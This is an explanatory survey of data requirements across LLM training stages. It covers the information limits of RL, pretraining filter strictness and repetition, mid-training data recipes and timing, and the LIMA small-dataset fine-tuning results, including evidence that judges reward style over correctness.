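OpenAI's early reasoning models suggest that the budget was a constraint. According to Epoch AI, the company used ten times as much compute to train o3 as for o1 four months earlier, and this almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. Extra compute can go into longer rollouts or more passes instead of new prompts, so the increase does not show how many more problems OpenAI used. But Epoch AI warned that further scaling could stall for lack of suitable difficult problems, which would hardly be a concern if a small fixed set were enough.

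### How much there is to learn from each FLOP

Examples differ in how much a model can learn from them, as well as in how much compute they take. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares pretraining and RL in these terms in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

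At the start of pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, which is the information needed to pick the correct one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This limit drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. Later, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and Ord estimates that only about 3 bits per token remain for most of the run.

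In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out one thing at the end of each rollout. If its chance of success is q, the result carries

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits on average. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when q is 50 percent. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets about 0.47 bits per rollout, and at 99 percent it gets only 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise.

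For a 10,000-token rollout, the reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. In the worked example, the web page provides about 3,000 bits late in pretraining for 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, while the RL prompt provides at most 8 bits for 1.9 × 10¹⁶. Per FLOP, the web page provides 40,000 times as much. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord puts the gap at a factor of around a million.

RL has produced large improvements from modest sets of prompts, even though each rollout provides so little information that RL might be expected to need enormous numbers of them. That expectation seems to conflict with the idea that later stages need less data. Either a model needs to gain only a little information at this stage, or bits are a poor measure of an example's value.

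Ord acknowledges limits to the argument. The figures are maximums, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit can raise the maximum in RL. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use.

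Ord guesses that RL works despite its low information rate because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a vast range of subjects. If so, the low rate would lead to weaker improvement in areas that developers did not train on. The bit counts alone cannot confirm this hypothesis.

Bits differ in value, and the difference matters a great deal. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) also gives a limit of k useful bits per prompt for k sampled answers with pass-or-fail rewards. But over many samples, the features of an answer that lead to success correlate with high rewards, and irrelevant features cancel out. A written solution in SFT doesn't separate the two, so the model has to learn the author's phrasing along with the method.

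One experiment trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 7,500 school-level maths word problems by freezing the model and training only a small set of added numbers that adjust its existing weights. With 13 such numbers, RL raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, while SFT reached 83. With 120, RL reached 95 percent and SFT 84.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits. The RL run had three epochs with four samples per problem, or 90,000 rollouts. At a maximum of one bit per rollout, the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the thirteen numbers could hold, so the one-bit limit didn't constrain training. The model evidently had most of the ability already, and RL needed to make only a small adjustment.

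The gain may overstate how much new skill the model acquired. In another set-up, Morris and colleagues list the same model, before this training, at 88 percent on the same kind of problems, so part of the improvement from 76 percent may have come from learning how to present answers. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A skill that the model lacked entirely would probably not fit into 208 bits.

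*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information SFT and RL each store. Tan, Du and Feng used each method to train the same small set of weights added to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, making three passes over 2,000 three-digit addition problems. SFT and RL reached about the same accuracy, 94 to 96 percent. The researchers measured how much better each model predicted its training answers than comparable unseen answers, and subtracted the same difference in models trained on other sums. SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and RL about 57.

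A ratio of about three is far smaller than the gaps in Ord's calculation, but the two are not strictly comparable because the answers here were only a few tokens long. The base model already solved 77 percent of the problems, so it often sampled the correct answer, and each time it did, the reward led to an update that made the whole answer more likely.

The one-bit limit did matter in another task from the same study, where the training data included secret two-digit codes that the model could not work out from the prompt. SFT stored 92 percent of the information in those codes and RL stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses were right. Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit restricts what RL can teach about answers the model rarely produces. New facts therefore belong in pretraining or SFT, but RL can improve a model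 a lot with few prompts when the model already succeeds some of the time.

There is a separate dispute over how much models improve as RL compute grows. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it typically takes 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when answering. Ord bases this estimate mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1. On a maths competition, 100 times as much compute when answering raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL training raised it from about 33 to 66 percent.

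Epoch AI replied that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cited a published comparison, at much smaller scale, in which a better RL algorithm raised scores more than twice as much as a standard one for each tenfold increase in compute. The reply weakens the case for a fixed rate of return from RL, but it does not address the information argument.

The information argument does not establish a low rate of return either. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, it would start behind, but each tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as it does in pretraining. RL's returns fall behind only if the information per FLOP keeps shrinking during training. Longer rollouts can cause that, and so can problems the model now solves almost every time. Developers can counter the second cause with new problems, and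 Epoch AI thinks better and more varied RL tasks account for a large part of the likely progress since o1 and o3.

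## Pretraining and mid-training: how strictly to filter, and when to use the best text

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect before pretraining, so Karpathy's "low-quality" label for internet documents does not mean that they train on whatever they find. Their choice of which pages to keep can change the compute needed to reach a given test score severalfold. How strict the filter should be depends on how much training the developer can do. Developers also often save their best text for mid-training.

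### From web crawl to training text

The Olmo 3 team followed the usual steps, starting from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the last from December 2024. Software extracted the readable text from each page's code, which gave 252.6 billion documents. Open-source tools for this step often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so Reflection AI wrote its own, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's 501-billion-parameter open model.

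Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of about 85 percent.

Ettinger and colleagues then removed duplicates in three passes. The first removed exact copies, which made up two-thirds of what was left, and reduced the collection to 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies that differed only in details such as headers and footers, leaving 9.8 billion. The third cut long repeated passages, such as menus and legal notices, which removed 14 percent of the text but few whole documents. That left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4 percent of the starting number, before any classifier had scored pages for quality.

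The team scored pages with fastText, a type of classifier small enough to run on billions of pages. Its training examples of good text were mostly questions with answers, including conversations with chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. Its examples of ordinary text came from lightly filtered web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, which is only one possible definition of quality. The team also sorted pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, for a total of 480 groups.

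To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. It fitted equations to the results to predict test performance for any mixture, then searched for the best one. The search favoured science, mathematics and software. When the team tried the new web mixture on models with a billion parameters, average performance improved, but performance fell on 13 of 54 tasks.

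The last step, quality-aware upsampling, sets how often each tier is repeated. A plain filter keeps every page above a cut-off once and drops the rest. Olmo 3 instead includes more copies of text as its quality rises. In the team's example, the mixture leaves out the bottom 40 percent of the text and includes the top 5 percent seven times, with fewer copies of the text in between. The team chose seven as the maximum based on experiments. To build a 250-billion-token mixture from a trillion tokens, a plain filter would take the best quarter once. Ettinger and colleagues got better results by taking several copies of the top 5 percent and filling the rest with single copies of other text.

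The mixture also repeated text from specialised sources. The pool held 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and the mixture used 152 billion, or about four and a half copies of each page on average.

### Quality classifiers since 2024

Two open projects from 2024 did much to establish this approach. DataComp-LM (DCLM) compared filtering methods on the same web crawl. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that a simple fastText classifier beat more elaborate methods in that comparison, including having a language model score each page. The classifier's positive examples came from the same Reddit forum and a set of synthetic instructions, both chosen by testing candidate sources on benchmarks. The resulting dataset kept about 1 percent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu instead scored pages for educational value. Both projects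 provided evidence that classifiers choose better text than rules alone.

Newer classifiers have improved on those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Reflection's team collected a small set of pages whose quality was obvious but which were chosen to be hard for a classifier to judge. Given one good page and one bad page, the team's own classifier ranked the good one higher 91 percent of the time. DCLM's did so 65 percent of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52 percent, barely above chance. The team decided which pages counted as good, so this comparison favours its classifier. A training test is more convincing. With the same web corpus and repetition schedule, models using the new ranking needed about 26 percent less compute than models using DCLM's to reach a given loss on general web text.

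The team also found that standard rules can be too strict for technical material. These rules would have removed about 1.8 trillion tokens from its selected web pages on mathematics, code and science, or 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each subject. The team therefore sorted pages by subject and then chose separate rules for each subject.

Developers can also use a classifier to select text that resembles benchmark questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranks web pages this way, using only the questions set aside for training. Across more than 500 training runs, models trained on the selected pages needed less than half as much compute as models trained on DCLM's dataset to reach the same average score. Compared with no quality selection, they needed about a tenth of the compute on a test of school science and more than half on one of everyday reasoning.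 But models trained on text selected for one group of tests did worse than the baselines on other tests. So part of what developers measure as pretraining quality is the text's relevance to the tasks tested, as with InstructGPT's fine-tuning data.

### Why a bigger budget calls for a looser filter

A strict filter leaves little text, so a long training run has to repeat it. The best-known study of repetition, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), found diminishing returns after about four epochs, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026).

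A common formula, explained in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), assumes that the value of each further pass decays exponentially. If a dataset has U unique tokens and training makes R passes after the first, all those passes together are worth as much as

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

fresh tokens. The constant R*, which researchers fit to experiments, controls how quickly repetition loses its value. The total can never exceed U × (1 + R*), however long training continues.

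With R* set to 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, so little is lost. Forty passes are worth only 14.9.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of cleaned text. A loose filter keeps half of it, or 5 trillion tokens. A strict filter keeps the best 5 percent, or 0.5 trillion tokens. Suppose also that each token in the strict set is worth 1.5 average tokens from the loose set the first time the model trains on it. The table gives the value of each choice in trillions of fresh, average tokens.

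| Tokens trained on | Passes, strict | Value, strict | Passes, loose | Value, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 trillion | 4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 trillion | 20 | 8.8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| 20 trillion | 40 | 11.2 | 4 | 18.6 |

The strict filter is much better at 2 trillion training tokens but much worse at 20 trillion. The two sets perform equally at about 7.8 trillion tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for a model with 30 billion parameters. Beyond that point, the strict set falls behind because repeating it can't make it worth more than 12 trillion tokens.

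The developer can do better than either filter by combining them. With 10 trillion training tokens, seven passes over the best 0.5 trillion use 3.5 trillion, and the remaining 6.5 trillion cover the rest of the loose set about 1.4 times. By the same formula, this mixture is worth 10.6 trillion, compared with 9.8 for the loose filter and 8.8 for the strict one. Olmo 3's upsampling curve is based on this reasoning.

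The example leaves out the harm that very heavy repetition can do to a model, which the formula doesn't allow for, and the possibility that the advantage of good text shrinks or grows with model size. But the general point, that choosing the right filter requires knowing the compute budget, doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Goyal and colleagues argued for it in 2024 using models that match images to captions.

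### Tests on language models

Avoiding repetition is one reason to loosen the filter, and a larger compute budget is another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a web dataset, with no text repeated. The best choice was 3 percent for budgets below 10²¹ FLOPs, 10 percent at around 10²², and 30 percent when extrapolated to 10²³. Larger models apparently benefit more from varied text, even when some of it is noisy. The shift was much more gradual when model size was fixed and only training length increased.

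Reflection's experiments for Beam come closer to how a large developer works. The team trained models of increasing size and limited each one's data so that a small model repeated its text about as often as the final model would. Otherwise, a short test run would never run out of the best text, and a strict filter would look better than it would be for the final model. The team divided the text into 20 quality tiers. The smallest models did best when trained on the top three tiers, and the largest did best on the top six.

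The final run was much longer than any of these tests, so the team kept nine tiers, or 45 percent of the text. They based this choice on their judgement of where the trend would lead and did not test it at full scale. Repeating better tiers up to about twice, instead of repeating all nine equally, reduced the compute needed by roughly another 10 percent.

The benchmark-matching study fitted its results with a formula in which the percentage kept equals 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is the compute in FLOPs. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, for which the formula gives 54 percent. This is close to 45 partly by luck, since the two projects started from differently cleaned text and the formula is extrapolated far beyond the runs it was fitted to. Smaller projects can reasonably filter more strictly. The larger model in *Loop the Loopies!* used less than a hundredth of Beam's compute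 in its first stage, and its developers chose four passes over a highly selected dataset because this had worked better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality one.

Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers should eventually stop filtering. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long they trained. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on all five filtered versions, even though the researchers measured loss on cleaned text, including educational pages.

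Junk text also did surprisingly little harm to large models. When Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together. But a model can't learn the right answer from text that consistently gives the wrong one.

These results give developers little guidance on what to do now. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a long run had to repeat them hundreds of times, far more than any real project would. Unfiltered text also needed much more training to overtake filtered text as the sample grew. For a model with a billion parameters, it overtook moderately filtered text after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, three when it had 2 billion and ten when it had 10 billion.

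Mohri and colleagues extend this pattern to a 240-trillion-token crawl and estimate that training without a filter would beat using the moderate one at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. They extrapolate from samples 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also compares one filter with none, but developers can instead keep weaker text and repeat it less.

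*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied the share of text kept across several model sizes and training lengths. After allowing for noise in the scores, it found no clear relationship between compute and the best share. It attributes its disagreement with the benchmark-matching study to that study's extrapolation. This criticism applies to the 30 percent figure, but the earlier increase from 3 to 10 percent fell within the range that the benchmark-matching study trained on.

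The evidence is more consistent when good text is extremely scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the top 1 percent of a small dataset came to 26 million tokens, and relaxing the filter to get more text always worked better than repeating those tokens.

These studies support stricter filtering for short pretraining runs and looser filtering for long ones, because good text runs out as the budget grows. They also support repeating the best text a few times in either case.

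### The case for saving good text until late

The same scarcity affects mid-training. A hundred billion tokens of excellent text would make up less than 2 percent of a 5.5-trillion-token pretraining run, but they can make up all the training data in a separate stage.

The learning rate gives another reason to use the best text late. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so each update changes the parameters less. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) explains that large early updates move the model away from its random starting point, while small late ones average out the noise of individual batches. On this argument, the last text has a lasting influence because little training follows to overwrite it, and the small final updates help the model learn what that text has in common.

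Many developers now apply the idea throughout pretraining. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a first stage in which the developers select pages by educational value across 26 broad subjects. From the second stage on, they raise the threshold, also select for difficulty, and sort pages into 14 academic and professional fields.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I*, turn the common view into a formal scheme. They divide data into five tiers:

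- **L0** is the raw crawl, which developers keep as an archive and do not train on directly.
- **L1** is text that has passed simple rules and duplicate removal.
- **L2** is text that a classifier has selected for its information content.
- **L3** is text that models or people have written or rewritten to textbook standard, mainly for stages such as mid-training.
- **L4** is checked knowledge in an organised form such as a database, which a model can look up when it answers.

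Methods that need little compute handle the large lower tiers, and more demanding ones, such as having a language model rewrite a page, are used only on text worth the extra compute. Wang, Fu and colleagues report that introducing higher tiers later in training consistently beat mixing all the tiers from the start.

However, their own datasets show that a higher tier need not be smaller, since developers can generate good text as well as find it. From L2 to L3, the English web data shrinks from 1.8 trillion tokens to 200 billion, but the mathematics data grows from 33 billion to 88 billion and the Chinese web data from 120 billion to 200 billion, because L3 includes model-generated text.

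### Three mid-training recipes

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture shows what developers put into this stage. The team drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.2 trillion.

| Type of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages, strictly filtered | 27% |
| Code | 20% |
| Mathematics, mostly written by models | 19% |
| Questions and answers | 14% |
| Worked reasoning | 8% |
| Instructions with answers | 6% |
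| Academic PDFs | 5% |

The ordinary web pages and PDFs are there to keep the model from drifting too far from its pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious example from Meta's Llama 3, which used 70 percent its usual pretraining mixture and 30 percent new datasets at this stage.

Ettinger and colleagues tested each candidate source in a short training run, typically with 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web. For many sources, they compared the result with a run on 10 billion web tokens, which separates the effect of the new text from the effect of extra training. Multiple-choice questions that a model had written from Reddit threads raised scores on a broad knowledge test by 3 points more than web text did. Several other synthetic datasets did worse than natural text, and the team dropped them.

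Although mid-training is short compared with pretraining, it could also benefit from more than a few billion tokens of a good source. Five billion tokens of cleaned-up Python code raised a programming score by 5 points, and a longer test with 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM further trained several families of finished base models on a smaller amount of data, about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science. Scores rose by 17 to 30 points on mathematical reasoning and 6 to 10 on coding, and general performance did not suffer. RL then added 3 to 8 points on coding and mathematics, and 17 to 20 on a difficult science test.

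IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* gives results for three of the models on a set of competition-style maths problems:

| Model | Base model | After mid-training | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Granite's average answer grew from 120 tokens to more than 2,200 in mid-training, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to write out the steps. Nemotron-H, which already wrote longer answers and did well, got slightly worse in mid-training and improved only with RL. The benefit of mid-training depends on what the base model can already do.

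According to IBM Research, models with the best mid-training recipe scored 29 to 42 points higher on average than models trained on the same data only in RL. One likely reason is that a model learns little from RL on problems it rarely solves, while mid-training can train it on correct solutions directly.

The largest of these recipes, from NVIDIA in October 2026, prepares models to work as programming agents. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on up to 500 billion tokens. Most of the data was natural material from software projects, such as whole code repositories and proposed changes with their discussions. Records of AI agents at work made up 10 percent of the data, and text from pretraining made up 20 percent.

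The team then gave every version of the model the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 100 billion tokens. On a test of fixing real software problems, the model solved 60.7 percent without mid-training, 64.1 percent after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 64.5 percent after 500 billion, so most of the gain came from the first 100 billion. On a version of the test covering several programming languages, the scores were 55.8, 57.4 and 62.8 percent, with most of the gain coming after the first 100 billion tokens.

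This recipe does not follow the common view very closely. The stage is several times as long as Olmo 3's, and the learning rate stays constant after a brief warm-up. The team saved its best agent records for supervised fine-tuning and used the rest, including attempts by older models, in mid-training. That fits the idea of rising standards, but the team made the choice in advance and did not test it against the alternative.

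### Does the gain come from the timing or the data?

The recipes above provide good evidence that the data helps, but much less that it has to come late. Olmo 3's short runs compare different text at the same point in training. The IBM comparison is with using the data even later, in RL. Singhal and colleagues compare 500 billion extra tokens with none, so their main result also includes the effect of more training. One of their smaller experiments used 100 billion tokens in both cases and found that including the agent records raised scores by 2.5 to 6.6 points over natural data alone, but it didn't test whether the timing mattered.

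To test the effect of timing, researchers have to keep the data and compute fixed and change only when the model sees the high-quality text. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) does this in more than 250 runs. In the main set-up, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens that included a fixed amount of high-quality mathematical text. The mathematical text all came at the end in some runs, while in others it started earlier and was mixed with web pages.

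Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, but saving it for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. This result held for different amounts of mathematics and for a second model design.

The reversal shows a conflict in the usual recipe. Text seen late in training has less training after it to weaken its effect, but the model makes only small updates from it if the learning rate has already fallen. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 percent of the period when the model saw that text.

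Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, reach a similar conclusion by changing the batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Smaller batches give more updates from the same tokens, but each update is noisier. Their method uses small batches when the better data starts and larger ones at the end. On a 15-billion-parameter model with 108 billion tokens of mid-training data, it raised average scores by 1.7 to 3 points over two standard schedules trained on the same data.

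Even within a late stage, the very end may not be the best place for the best text. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), a model continued training while its learning rate fell to zero. Good text helped more in the middle of that period than at the end, at all three starting learning rates tested.

An abrupt late change can also do harm. Liu and colleagues introduced code at different points in the pretraining of small models, in mixtures of 10 to 80 percent code. Starting early let them use a large share of code, which gave the biggest gains on code. When they started 105 billion tokens into pretraining, the 80 percent mixture did substantially worse than the 10 percent one.

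The result also depends on when researchers measure it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) divided a fixed amount of music-related text between pretraining and a later stage. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model slightly worse at music immediately afterwards, but after further training on chemistry, the model retained more of what it had learned about music. A test at the end of mid-training can therefore favour late placement, even though the model still has to go through fine-tuning and RL.

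Most of these timing experiments used small models and measured loss on text, so they can't establish the best schedule for a frontier model. They do show that late placement isn't always better. Late placement also has the practical advantage of making new sources easier to test. A developer can try out a source on a nearly finished model with 10 billion tokens, but testing it from the beginning of Olmo 3's pretraining would take 550 times as many.

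## Fine-tuning for instructions: how far a thousand examples go

Much of the case for small, carefully chosen datasets goes back to one experiment on supervised fine-tuning. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples at a time when some other teams used millions. People often liked its answers as much as those of the leading commercial chatbots. Alignment here means making a model useful to the people who talk to it. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call it a recurring finding that small curated sets match or beat large, weakly filtered ones.

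### The LIMA experiment

The team started from Meta's LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow articles, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the other 200. From Stack Exchange, they took highly rated questions and kept only answers that scored at least 10, were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and didn't use the first person or refer to other answers. The resulting examples covered a wide range of questions, all answered in the style of the same helpful assistant.

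The set contained about 750,000 tokens. The team trained the model on it for 15 passes and chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading the model's answers to 50 held-out prompts.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. For each prompt, they saw one answer from each of two models and chose the better answer or called it a tie.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better |
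|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These models differed from LIMA in both base model and fine-tuning. A fairer comparison used the same LLaMA base model, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples written by another language model. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and rated 25 of the 50 as excellent.

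Zhou and colleagues tested quality, diversity and quantity separately on a model with 7 billion parameters, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. For quality, they trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with and without their filters, and the filters raised the average grade by about half a point. For diversity, they compared the filtered examples with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all answer "how to" questions. Stack Exchange did better, though the two sites differ in other ways too. For quantity, they doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples repeatedly, up to 16 times the original, and the grade stayed flat.

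The grading instructions weaken all three results. A complete, detailed and insightful answer could get only a 5 if its structure was poor, and the top grade required an orderly layout with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The filters had also removed short answers, so part of the half-point gain may reflect length and layout. If a model trained on 16 times as many examples were right more often, grades that reward layout could easily fail to reflect this.

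### Why a small set might be enough

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all of its abilities during pretraining. They write that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", where a subdistribution is one part of the wide range of text that the base model can already produce.

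Pretraining text includes forum arguments, exam papers, encyclopaedia articles and patient explanations, and a base model might continue a bare question in any of these styles. If fine-tuning only has to select one style, the model has little to learn, since choosing among 1,024 equally likely styles takes 10 bits of information. Every example in a consistent dataset also repeats the same choice, so the updates reinforce each other and carry over to questions on any subject. Learning facts is different, because an example that gives the height of one mountain doesn't help the model learn the height of another.

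Two smaller experiments fit this explanation. LIMA's training set had no conversations with more than one exchange. Adding 30 of them raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45 to 76 percent and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The other experiment added six examples with unusual layouts, such as a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan with all the requested sections, although its training data contained no marketing plans.

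The tests were small, but 30 conversations probably couldn't have taught the model much beyond a format. The results don't show that a format is all fine-tuning ever needs to teach.

### Measuring the adaptation in bits

The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with weights θ, the complexity is

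C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which program P, using θ, scores at least δ on T.

The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program if that program can use a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "short", so they plotted how the score rises with program length.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the team built many programs and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper limit on the complexity, since a shorter program might exist. The length includes the script and any data or weights stored with it, but not the model or ordinary software libraries. Some programs put a few worked examples in the prompt. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them, or store a small set of extra weights. The model compresses the stored text, so text it predicts well takes up few bits.

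Before adaptation, Olmo 3 32B and two smaller models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones barely improved on that. On a test of following instructions that software can check, such as writing without commas, all three models reached their best scores with programs of about 1.25 megabytes.

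In one far less compact result, SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. That score was 58.4 percent, well below the finished SmolLM3's 82.8 percent. The finished model's post-training used 37.5 billion unique tokens, including material based on this test's training questions.

The short programs are good evidence that pretrained weights already contain most of what these tasks require. They are much weaker evidence about how much data a developer needs, because a program's length doesn't include the search needed to find it. A six-digit combination for a safe contains about 20 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. The longest programs in the study stored extra weights that the team had trained on the full datasets of 395,000 maths examples and 37,000 instruction-following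 examples. A developer with only 1,000 examples might not have found weights that worked as well.

The medium-length programs are more informative about data. The best of them stored a subset of the training examples and fine-tuned the model on it, so their length depends directly on how much data they used. They scored higher than programs that only supplied a prompt, but the highest scores still tended to come from the longer programs with trained weights.

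### Whether judges reward style or correctness

LIMA's main result depends on which answers people preferred, and people can prefer an answer that is wrong. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes worse. The workers had apparently missed errors in confident, well-organised answers.

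More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model improved both ratings and test scores. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the models quickly picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. However, the team also trained on about 6,000 examples that resembled one of the factual tests, and accuracy on that test rose sharply, so fine-tuning could improve more than style when the data matched the task.

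Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers in several ways and had another model judge them again. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 percent. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. They also compared publicly available post-training methods and found that the amount of SFT data and the diversity of its prompts best predicted scores on tests with known answers.

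Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, applied this concern to LIMA's own data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of new maths problems and the maths version 46.5 percent. GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging instructions, compared the two models' answers to the same problems and rated the LIMA version's answer better 84.4 percent of the time and the maths version's better 0.24 percent of the time.

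On questions that require several steps of reasoning, the judge did prefer the more accurate model, which was the one trained for that task. But the maths result is extreme enough that a preference score shouldn't count as evidence of correctness without a separate check.

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the amount of data, with up to about 10,000 examples per task. Across maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, the score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

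P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. This can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100 percent, but the curves had not levelled off within the range tested. Formatting mistakes on maths and multi-step questions mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew.

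Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this doesn't refute the hypothesis as they define it, because reaching a good score may take little information even if reaching the best possible score takes much more. That seems right, but it makes their version of the hypothesis less useful for deciding how much data to collect, since a developer who wants the last 10 points on a maths test may still need thousands more examples.

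Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a finished model's improvement is style. They took two Llama 2 base models and trained only the last layer to copy the predictions of the finished chat models. This layer converts the model's internal results into probabilities for the next token.

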